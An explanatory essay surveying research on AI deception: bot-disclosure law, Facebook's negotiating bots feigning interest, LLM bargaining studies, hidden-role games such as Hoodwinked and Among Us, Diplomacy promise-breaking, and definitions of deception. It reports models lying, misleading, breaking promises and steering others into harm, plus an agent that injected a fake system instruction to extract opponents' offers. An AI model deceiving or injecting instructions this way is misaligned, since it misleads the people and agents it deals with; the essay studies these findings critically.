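Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty.

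This wording does not limit the duty to conversation. A program like AlphaStar, which learned to play and fights a person in real time, could well count as interacting directly with that person. The exception would cover a monster in a single-player game, because nobody thinks a person is controlling it, but it would be hard to apply to an ordinary-looking account on a ranked ladder. It is harder to judge whether a general notice that bots may appear, as in PUBG, is enough. The duty is to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, which suggests more than warning them that they might be. But a player who has read the notice could hardly claim not to know that machines take part.

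The Act may not cover simple bots at all. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed formula that assigns scores to invented usernames would probably fall outside this definition. Even if Papaya had used machine learning to choose the scores, one could dispute whether a number in a ranking interacts with anybody. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that might have covered a trial like CICERO's.

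California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. The law therefore doesn't need to define AI, and a bot's technical sophistication makes no difference. The law also covers interacting as well as communicating, so an opponent that sends no messages could qualify.

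The law applies only if someone uses a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, and does so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. The deception must also be intended to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

AlphaStar and CICERO would fall outside this law, since neither was used to sell anything or win votes. PUBG's bots may have kept people playing long enough to buy something, but the link to a sale is remote, and the general notice would make an intention to mislead harder to prove. Papaya's bots come closest to being covered, because they had names and profiles and encouraged people to pay further entry fees. A court would still have to decide whether an invented score is a communication with deceptive content. It arguably is, because a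 score beside a username implies that somebody played the same deck and got that score.

The British Gambling Commission's disclosure rule for poker robots fits tournaments like Papaya's better, because it does not depend on how advanced the programs are or whether they talk. But it applies to licensed gambling, and Papaya's business depended on its games not counting as gambling.

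## Bargaining agents that misstated what they wanted

In bargaining, a player can gain by hiding how much they want something, because a partner who knows can demand more for it. The negotiating bots that Facebook, now Meta, trained in 2017 sometimes did this by pretending to want worthless items. The researchers had also told the people bargaining with the bots that their partners were human.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

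In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each. Some items were worth something to both players, so they could not both score 10. The players exchanged messages and then separately entered the split they thought they had agreed on. If the entries differed, or if the players gave up after ten turns, both scored zero.

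The team collected 5,808 conversations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained a neural network to imitate them. Given a set of values and the conversation so far, the network predicted what a person would write next. The resulting bot wrote fluently but was too willing to compromise.

The team used reinforcement learning to make the bot bargain harder. The bot negotiated with a copy of the imitation bot, which did not learn, and adjusted its wording according to its final score. When both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

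The team also had the bot plan during the conversation. Before each message, it generated 10 candidates, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average result. Lewis and colleagues tested each method alone and both together against people:

| Bot | Bot's average score | Partner's average score | Ended in a deal | Bot's score when there was a deal |
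|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal*, says the best bot, which used both methods, matched human negotiators. The bot did slightly better than its partners and got good terms when it reached a deal, but 43% of its conversations ended without one. By comparison, people who bargained with each other reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

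Lewis and colleagues explain that the bots trained or programmed to pursue points tended to repeat the same demand in different words. People often chose to score nothing rather than give in. The bot with both methods had practised against the imitation bot, which gave in much more easily than people do. Against that partner, it reached a deal 94.4% of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2.

### What the researchers told the partners

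Lewis and colleagues disclose the concealment in a single sentence. They told people that their partners were human, as they had when collecting the training conversations, and report that few people seemed to realise they were talking to machines. They do not say how many noticed, or whether anybody told the participants afterwards.

The researchers hid the bot's identity by telling people that their partner was human, so the bot did not have to claim to be a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later gave some players a similar false label in their prisoner's dilemma experiment. Facebook cites people's failure to notice the bots as evidence that the bots could hold fluent conversations, but leaves out that these people had been told their partner was human. People who have been told this have little reason to look for a machine, especially in a conversation of five to seven turns about hats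 and books.

The scores might also have been different if people had known their partner was a bot. People may walk away from a stubborn partner partly to punish them, and might not bother to punish a machine. Or they might have given a known machine even less than they gave this one. Lewis and colleagues had no group who knew they were bargaining with a bot, so either is possible.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), researchers used the opposite falsehood, telling participants that artificial agents held or controlled some positions in a group negotiation when every player was human. They explained this at the end. This design can show how people treat a supposed machine, but not how they respond to a real, undisclosed one. To find out how much concealment helped Facebook's bot, researchers would need to label the same bot truthfully for some partners and falsely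 for others.

### The worthless books

In the paper's example of feigned interest, the bot and a person had four books, two hats and one ball to divide. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and ball were worth nothing to it. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, and the ball and each hat were worth 2.

The bot first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books it did not need. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted and scored 6, while the bot scored the maximum of 10.

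The person was not entirely honest either. They turned down the first offer by saying the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them.

The bot said nothing false in this exchange, and its demand would mislead the other person only if they took it as a sign of what the bot values. It is unclear whether the demand helped, since the person might have accepted the second offer if the bot had made it first. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but do not say how many, or how often the bots that used it got better deals.

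### An honest and a feigned opening

An invented example shows how the tactic can pay. A bot and its partner divide one hat, two books and two balls, with these values:

| | Hat | Each book | Each ball | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Partner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If the partner doesn't know what the bot values and judges fairness by whether the bot makes concessions, they will accept a split once the bot gives up one kind of item it asked for.

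If the bot is honest, it says, "I'd like the hat and the books. I don't need the balls." The partner asks for a concession, and the bot gives up the books, which are worth less to it than the hat. The bot gets the hat and scores 6, and the partner gets the books and balls and scores 8.

If the bot feigns interest in the balls, it says, "I really need the balls, and I'd like the hat and the books too." When the partner asks for a concession, the bot gives up the balls. The bot now scores 10 with the hat and the books, and the partner scores 4 with the balls.

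Both splits are worth 14 points in total, so feigning interest only moved the two books, worth 4 points to either player, from the partner to the bot.

Feigning interest has risks. If an honest opening always leads to a deal worth 6 points, feigning interest to get 10 is better on average only if it leads to a deal more than 60% of the time. The partner might also reply, "Keep the balls, then, and I'll take the books." The bot would then score 6, the same as by being honest, while the partner would score only 4 and the balls would go to the player who has no use for them. As with other cheap talk, the request has no effect on a partner who has learned to ignore it.

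### How a score can teach the tactic

No rule in the training mentioned lying. After each practice conversation, the reinforcement learning method made the words the bot had used more likely if it had scored above its running average, and less likely if it had scored below. For each word, the strength of this adjustment depended on

0.95ⁿ × (score − average score),

where n is the number of words from there to the end of the conversation.

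Suppose the bot in the invented example has averaged 7 points, and its opening comes 20 words before the end of the conversation. Since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, the feigned opening that led to 10 points, 3 above average, gets an adjustment of 0.36 × 3, or about +1.1. The honest opening that led to 6 points, 1 below average, gets 0.36 × (−1), or about −0.4. Over many conversations, these adjustments lead the bot to ask for the balls more often. The formula does not include whether the bot wanted what it asked for.

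Planning can produce the same behaviour without this training. If simulated partners concede more after the bot asks for the balls, that request gets the highest average score and the bot sends it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the imitation bot would rarely write a deceptive message, because people in the training conversations were generally honest, but that such a message could still score well.

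This is better evidence of purpose than there was for AlphaStar's decoys. The planning bot chose its messages by simulating what would follow, including the partner's replies, but it simulated words and final splits, not what the partner believed. Lewis and colleagues write that their bots "learnt to deceive", which they call a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs. The experiment shows that the bots could produce messages that misled people, but not that they had this skill.

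The bots also sometimes sent misleading messages that began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a failure of coherence. They suggest that such openings usually came at the end of conversations in the training data, with little haggling afterward, so the bots' simulations predicted that partners would accept whatever followed. If so, the false "Deal" and the request for worthless books could have had the same origin, since both led to higher scores with simulated partners, whether or not people found them convincing.

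### How imitation could teach it

A person who values only the hats may ask for the books as well, to have something to trade. A bot trained on such conversations could learn to ask for a wide range of items and then narrow its demands, without calculating any advantage. Even if most of the 5,808 conversations were honest, a few hagglers would have provided examples. When the imitation bot talked with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data.

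The bot could also have asked for worthless items by mistake. A bot that gives too little weight to its own item values will sometimes ask for the wrong items and then accept the right ones, and in a transcript this looks the same as feigned interest.

Facebook's announcement says the bot discovered the tactic itself, but also that people use it regularly, which makes it more plausible that the bot imitated them. A Quartz article excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie* reported that the company was not sure whether the bot had learned the tactic from people or found it by accident.

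Lewis and colleagues published their code and training conversations, so other researchers could count how often people, the imitation bot and the reward-trained bot each ask for an item worth nothing to them and later give it up for something valuable. If the imitation bot does this as often as people do, and the reward-trained bot does it no more often, the reward is not needed to explain the behavior. If the rate rises with reward training, the reward probably strengthened the behavior.

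### What won a large negotiation contest

Later bargaining experiments have mostly used general-purpose language models, which people can steer with written instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. These agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times, over the price of furniture, a rental contract and a job contract.

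GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness. Agents with warmer instructions earned more points on average, mainly because they reached more deals. When they did reach one, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. The instructions also differed in other ways, so these results do not prove that adding warmth to a particular agent would improve its score.

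MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples of how much an agent's instructions mattered. The creator of "The Art of the Deal" told the agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and gaining value for itself. Its warmth was a tactic, so a partner who took it as a sign of generosity would have been wrong.

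The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared carefully before each negotiation and hid its reasoning from the other side. Human negotiators do much the same when they don't reveal their lowest price, which is different from stating a false one.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", did make a false statement. It sent opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked for their planned offers and assured them that the agent would not see the answers. The agent then used the answers in bargaining. This made it one of the best agents at gaining value for itself, but opponents rated it poorly, and those ratings counted toward its score in the contest. The person who wrote the agent's instructions designed this trick, so the agent's success shows that the trick worked on other language models, but not that a model would invent it.

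The main analysis covers warmth, dominance and results, not whether the agents told the truth about what they wanted. Other studies measured truthfulness more directly.

### How often models misstate their limits

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in exercises from business-school negotiation courses, including job offers and price haggling. A judge assessed the transcripts for lies. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with single or low double digits for xAI's models. Since the models faced similar exercises, such large differences suggest that lying depends on how developers train a model as well as on the game's incentives.

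Lying was apparently not necessary for a good result. When copies of xAI's Grok 4 negotiated a job offer with each other, they created significantly more joint value than pairs of business students did. But this exercise rewarded players for finding terms that suited both sides, so honesty may have been more useful there than in haggling over a single price.

A researcher can judge honesty more precisely by assigning each model a price limit and comparing that limit with what the model tells the other side. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did this with five models that bought and sold cheap goods such as rice, soap and tuna. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a higher maximum, so a deal could always benefit both. In some games both sides knew both limits, in some only one side did, and in others each knew only its own.

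In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller could accept as little as $1.29 but offered $1.95 and called it a "fair price". In another game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller went further and stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

GPT-5.2 rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full help to the other side. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models seldom lied outright but often misled. Calling $1.95 fair is therefore more typical than inventing a minimum price.

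The agents did not gain from their misleading claims. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller who knew both limits got only 29% of the available gain on average, while the less informed buyer got 70%. When the buyer was the informed side, it got 32% and the seller got 68%. The other models showed the same pattern, which is the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the less informed side making extreme opening offers and the informed side conceding towards them.

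A model's written reasoning can help show whether a misleading offer was deliberate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined this in simulated supply deals. A buyer who expects high demand for a product can gain by pretending to expect low demand, because a seller who knows the truth can charge more. The researchers classified the strategy in the buyers' reasoning at each turn. High-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns on average, while low-demand buyers tried the opposite in 1.3%.

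This difference fits the incentives and is hard to explain as random error. But in most turns the high-demand buyers did not try to hide their high demand, and their opening offers often revealed it. When buyers moved first, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average, compared with 41.6 for those with low demand.

Misstating a limit can also leave both sides worse off. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller in which the seller exaggerated its cost. The seller rejected a final price of 26, which would have gained it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and there was no trade. The seller may have rejected the price because it was below the cost it had claimed, but one conversation is not enough to establish that.

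### Training a language model for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also reused the central idea of the 2017 experiment with a newer model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its reward was its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. As in 2017, the reward included no term for honesty.

In one set-up the team trained only the buyer, and in another only the seller. Each became better at getting a favourable price, but its honesty rating fell, by 0.35 points for the buyer and by as much as 0.72 for the seller. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

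Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the deception came from maximising profit alone. The ratings fit this, but the judge saw the offers and the true limits as well as the messages, so it may have marked the trained model down partly for greedy prices rather than false statements. In one example from another set-up, where the team trained buyer and seller together, the model wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries before and after training, and only its offers became more extreme. Checking only the explicit claims about limits against the true figures would show whether training for profit had taught the model to lie or just to ask for more.

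## Language models that hide their role or break promises in social games

The sellers in the bargaining experiments could have told the truth about their price limits and still made a deal. In Werewolf, some players must hide the truth to win, because the rules assign them a secret role and they lose if the others discover it.

### One round of Werewolf

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which a minority who know everyone's role play against a majority who know only their own. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves are the minority and the villagers are the majority.

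Suppose seven people play and two are werewolves. At night the werewolves secretly kill a villager, which leaves six players. By day everyone talks and votes to eliminate one suspect. If the werewolves admitted their role, the four villagers could vote one of them out that day and the other the next. If the werewolves pass as villagers so well that the vote is no better than a random draw, the chance of eliminating a werewolf that day is two in six.

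Staying silent doesn't help a werewolf much, because every villager will readily say "I'm a villager" and a player who avoids saying it stands out. In Carminati and colleagues' more formal version, the hidden side can only send messages that an ordinary player might have sent. They also assume that the werewolves know how the villagers plan to play. Otherwise the villagers could agree on a password, ask everyone for it in the first round and expose the werewolves at once.

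The rules of Werewolf require some players to hide their roles, so a program that says "I'm a villager" when it is a werewolf is playing as intended. In Among Us, impostors must also look innocent while moving around the ship, and the crew can win by finishing their repairs or by voting out the impostors.

### Rewarding a program for misleading others

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded deception directly in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. Most of the programs described so far misled opponents, if at all, as a by-product of maximising their score or imitating people.

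The main experiment used a game with six soldiers on a small map. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag the general to the edge, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier only harvests trees. Red can see which team a nearby soldier belongs to, but blue and green cannot. The soldiers cannot talk, so the blue soldiers must judge the others by their actions.

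During training, red received a bonus for actions that would make other players less likely to think it was red. For each observer, the bonus was

−ln(ρ), where ρ = (chance of the action if the soldier is red) ÷ (average chance of the action over all three roles).

The average weights each role by how likely the observer thinks it is. After seeing the action, the observer should multiply the probability that the soldier is red by ρ, so a red soldier gains when ρ is below 1, because suspicion falls, and loses when it is above 1.

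In an invented example, a blue soldier has seen nothing yet, so it judges the other five soldiers by the team sizes alone. One of the five is red, one is green and three are blue, so it gives each of them a 20% chance of being red.

| Red's action | Chance if red | Chance if green | Chance if blue | Observer's belief in red afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots towards the general | 50% | 5% | 5% | 71% | −1.27 |
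| Walks to a tree | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | +0.69 |

Red has to estimate these chances as the observer would see them. A shot towards the general gives red away if the observer knows that red can see the general, but may reveal little if the observer is unaware of the general. Red therefore has to estimate what the observer thinks red knows. A separate part of its network learned to do this by comparing its estimates with the other players' actual predictions, which were available during training.

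Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of players with the bonus and four without. Blue players gave an average probability of 0.707 to the other players' true roles when facing a red soldier trained without the bonus, and 0.617 when facing one trained with it. They put guessing from team sizes alone at 0.659 and conclude that blue players would have done better by ignoring what they saw. That conclusion is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, which includes 0.659.

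The bonus did little to help red win. Red scored 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescued the general, and 5 if time ran out. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, which means it must still have lost more than 80% of its games.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The researchers suggest that deception helped red less than they had expected, or that a good deceptive strategy was hard to find. The green soldier became deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red had started to pass as green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it.

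Of the cases so far, this experiment most clearly links a program's training to its opponents' beliefs. CICERO's planning component, by contrast, considered only moves. But people chose to reward the deception, and the part of the network that estimated beliefs was needed only during training. The finished red player acted on what it saw, using behavior that had misled others in the past.

### Language models as killers in *Hoodwinked*

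Language models made it possible to play these games in conversation. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a small group of models played characters locked in an imaginary house. Most had to find a key and escape, while one had to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors took turns making a statement, then voted on whom to banish.

In one game, a player named Sally reported seeing Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena answered that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally was trying to frame her. A third player, who had seen nothing, found Sally more convincing.

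O'Gara tested four OpenAI models in both roles, from GPT-3 Ada, the weakest, to GPT-4, and ran 50 or 100 games for each combination. The table shows the share of games in which the players banished the killer.

| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
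| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

In 18 of 24 comparisons between two language models playing the killer, the more advanced model escaped banishment more often. Almost all of this advantage came from the jump from GPT-3 models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer model did better in all 16 comparisons across that jump, but the more advanced model did better in only two of the other eight.

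Detection improved nearly as much as deception. On average across the figures in the table, players banished the killer in 57% of games when one of the two GPT-3 models played the role, and in 30% when one of the two newer models did. When GPT-3 models played the innocent side, they banished the killer in 32% of games, compared with about 55% for the newer models.

Discussion helped the innocent players overall. With GPT-3.5 on both sides, they banished the killer in 32% of games without discussion and 43% with it. But eyewitnesses played by GPT-3 Curie voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and only 70% after it. The killer may have persuaded some of them to doubt what they had seen, or a weak model may have lost track of the facts in a longer text. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly.

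### Eighteen models in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested later models in a text version of *Among Us*. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, and the impostors also won if the crew did not finish within 50 steps. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, randomly assigning models to the seven places.

They gave every model two ratings based on the Elo system used in chess: one for its results as an impostor, called Deception Elo, and one for its results as a crewmate, called Detection Elo. All ratings started at 1,500. An impostor's expected chance of winning was

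1 ÷ (1 + 10^((C − I)/400)),

where I is the impostor's rating and C is the crewmates' average. An impostor rated 1,600 against a crew averaging 1,500 should therefore win 64% of the time. It gained about 11.5 points for a win and lost about 20.5 for a defeat.

Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others. As crewmates, they did about as well as smaller models without this training. A separate set of 400 games between two openly available models fits this pattern. Meta's Llama 3.3, the larger model, won more often as an impostor, while Microsoft's Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

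The ratings may exaggerate the difference. An impostor is one of two players on its side, while a crewmate is one of five, and the teammates are models of varying ability. A very good detective among four poor ones will still often lose the vote, so the same gain in skill should improve a crewmate's results less than an impostor's. Filling each side with copies of one model would avoid this problem.

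Both ratings also include skills that have little to do with deceiving or detecting. An impostor can win by choosing when to kill, and a crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying an impostor. *Hoodwinked*, in which one model controlled the killer and another controlled all the innocent players, found gains on both sides. But it tested much older models, so the pattern may have changed.

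*Four Bridges*, the game with one deadly room, provides newer evidence on detection. When the agent who knew which room was deadly honestly warned the others, they often doubted the warning. Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt in 84% of these cases and Claude Fable 5 in 76%. Of the agents who voiced doubt, 44% then entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who voiced none. These strong models were poor at recognising a true warning, but they did not know that anyone had inside information. When they knew this, an agent entered the deadly room in only one of 229 honest runs.

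### Which statements count as lies

Because win records don't show how often players lied, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini score each step of the 400 games from 1 to 10, separately for lying and for deception. They defined lying as saying something false, and deception as acting or speaking to mislead others for an advantage, even with true statements. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust.

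The judge also saw each player's role and private reasoning. Knowing the role helps the judge check whether a statement is true, but it can bias the judge towards calling an impostor's ordinary remark deceptive. The paper acknowledges that its deception labels correlate very strongly with being an impostor.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise deception from the activity inside Phi-4. One probe, trained on material unrelated to Among Us, scored a randomly chosen deceptive step higher than an honest one 99% of the time. For lies, the figure was 94%. But a probe could do well on deception just by detecting that the model had been told it was an impostor. The researchers raise this possibility, and they found that the probes also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

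To separate lying from playing the impostor, researchers need crewmates who lie and impostors who tell the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes Among Us statements from seven newer model set-ups, but crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers replayed 1,616 situations with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. A judge labelled each statement in two passes by comparing it with what the player knew, and the researchers kept only statements on which the two passes agreed. They also left out statements that were misleading but not false.

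That last group may be large. In Milkowski's games between copies of Llama 3.2, equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements classed as deceptive, while outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Google's Gemini classified the statements, and its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a 50-statement sample. An equivocating impostor might say it had been near Storage but hadn't really seen what happened. This vagueness is hard to judge because a crewmate who saw nothing might say much the same.

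The impostors gained little from deception, since none of its types predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games where players ejected more people, which Milkowski attributes to social pressure. But those games also had more votes, and probably more meetings in which to say something vague, so pressure may not be the reason.

Text-only games also leave out some ways to mislead. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into Minecraft, where models see images of their surroundings and can deceive through movement as well as speech.

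### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy assigns no secret roles, so a player can try to win while keeping every promise. CICERO needed special training to play it, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes their system for letting ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation. The tested model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six powers.

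The researchers tracked the promises that four of the tested models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises and sorted them by type, and a second copy compared them with the orders France gave next. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as non-aggression pacts | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
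| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support for a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

All four models broke promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall rate, at 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the highest, at 51.2%. Differences in the kinds of promises the two models made explain little of this gap. Nearly half of Kimi's promises were about joint attacks, but with Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi would still have broken about 48%.

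Duffy and colleagues see a strategic pattern, since the models mostly kept promises that required little of them and broke those that would have limited their freedom. But incompetence could produce much the same pattern, because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one exact order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid across the models they tested, and support orders were a frequent problem. With the basic instructions, Mistral Small also ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, an order that keeps a promise of neutrality and breaks a promise of support, whatever the model had planned.

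Like the earlier counts for CICERO, the figures therefore show broken commitments rather than lies. They are also rough. The judges were all GPT-4o, run with different settings, and on 50 test messages they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate after allowing for chance.

As most models gained territory, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, but Claude Opus 4 did not. Its ratings of other players are not evidence that it kept its word.

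#### How much the instructions mattered

The wording of the instructions changed how aggressively the models played. The researchers urged models to attack in successive versions, and in the final one they claimed that holding still never wins and that units are "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral Small's orders that kept units in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the final version, up from three.

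These tests measured orders and wins, not honesty, so they don't show whether the aggressive wording led to more broken promises. The researchers could find out by tracking promises under each version. In the main comparison, they gave all four models the same plain instructions to avoid steering them, so the instructions alone can't explain why Kimi broke more promises than Gemini, although they may have raised or lowered every model's rate.

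In another experiment, researchers told a model playing Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, to win the others over by a specific method, such as reason, a sincere apology or lying. Lies improved a power's attitude towards Turkey in 11% of attempts, and a message disguised as an administrator's command did so in 31%. Lies and apologies worked better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy, at least on Mistral Small, the only model that received these messages. Because the researchers chose the method, the experiment shows how easily Mistral Small can be misled but not whether the models playing Turkey would have chosen to lie.

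### Is a lie told in a role evidence about the model?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call the deception in their games natural and open-ended. The models did come up with their own alibis, and the prompts give the rules and objectives without demanding lies, as described in a LessWrong post about the project, also titled *Among Us*. But an impostor has to mislead the crew to follow its prompt, which gives it the mission of eliminating crewmates and instructs it to "craft your speech carefully" because everyone will vote on who the impostor is.

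Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that winning Among Us requires deception, and that the models' training data probably included text about the game. An impostor's lie is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat a user who asked it for the truth. The opponents were other language models, which have no money or reputation to lose and may be easier or harder to fool than people. O'Gara put *Hoodwinked* online so that people could play against GPT-3.5, but the published experiments pitted models only against each other.

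A test would be more informative if it gave a model both a reason to deceive and a workable honest alternative. *Four Bridges* comes closer to this because the informed agent has no deceptive role and can get the maximum score by sharing what it knows and agreeing who goes where. The agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive behaviour.

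Across all eight models, the informed agent still acted deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Opus 5 usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone there. The 73% figure includes this kind of silence, so it would be lower under a stricter definition of deception. But all eight models had the same instructions, so the range from 6% to 100% must largely reflect differences between them.

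The instructions still mattered, because they told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model may also treat a deadly room in a game less seriously than a real danger. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Opus 5's behaviour, lowering its rate from 100% to 76%.

Despite these doubts about motive, a model's ability to deceive matters even if it only deceives when told to. Anyone can write a prompt like the impostor's, so a fraudster doesn't need a model that lies unprompted. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the game stands in for situations in which deception would help an agent reach some other goal. If training rewards reaching that goal, as it did for the trained sellers in the bargaining experiments, a model can use its ability to deceive to get there.

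Two results count against expecting deception to disappear as models become more capable, though neither shows that models will deceive people more as they improve. In the Among Us games, newer models tended to have higher deception ratings, but there was no similar trend for detection. In *Four Bridges*, the more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI were no less deceptive than the cheaper ones in the same family.

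Attempts to reduce deception by modifying models directly have had mixed success. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adjusted Llama 3.3's internal activity to make impostors more honest, the impostors either carried on as before or wrote nonsense. A newer method worked much better in *Four Bridges*, where it cut deception by the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 86% of runs to none. Extra training for honesty cut it to 6%. But the honest versions got a food room to themselves less often, in 27% of runs under the strongest adjustment and 37% after the extra training, compared with 80% for the unmodified model. The set-up may explain part of the drop, because the other agents responded faster and could take the safe rooms first. Even so, a developer who cared only about the score would have had little reason to make the model honest.

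## How researchers classify these cases

In the game with one deadly room, the rate of deception depended partly on whether silence counted as deception. The definition matters just as much for the older cases. Park and colleagues call CICERO's girlfriend message a lie, but someone who thinks deception requires an intention to mislead may not count it as deception.

### Definitions based on effects

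Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A machine can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. Its behaviour must regularly leave people with false beliefs, and this must happen because the system is optimising for something other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text.

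The definition can cover true statements. In *Hoodwinked*, the murder game set in a locked house, models playing the killer often made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." That sentence is true, but players who had not seen the murder were less likely to identify a killer who talked like this, so Park and colleagues consider the remarks deceptive.

Some researchers sort specialised game programs by the kind of deception they used. CICERO manipulated, AlphaStar feinted and Pluribus bluffed. Their categories for language models include strategic deception, in which a system reasons that deceiving someone will help it reach a goal. Their examples are GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment and the false alibis that models gave when playing killers in the game *Hoodwinked*. Another category is imitation, in which a model repeats falsehoods from its training text.

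A case can fit more than one category. Park and colleagues discuss the girlfriend message under manipulation, and say in an appendix that CICERO's goal was to win by building trust. The language model was probably only copying the way people excuse an absence, which would make the message closer to imitation. Park and colleagues' definition could cover the message either way, since imitating text is also an outcome other than the truth.

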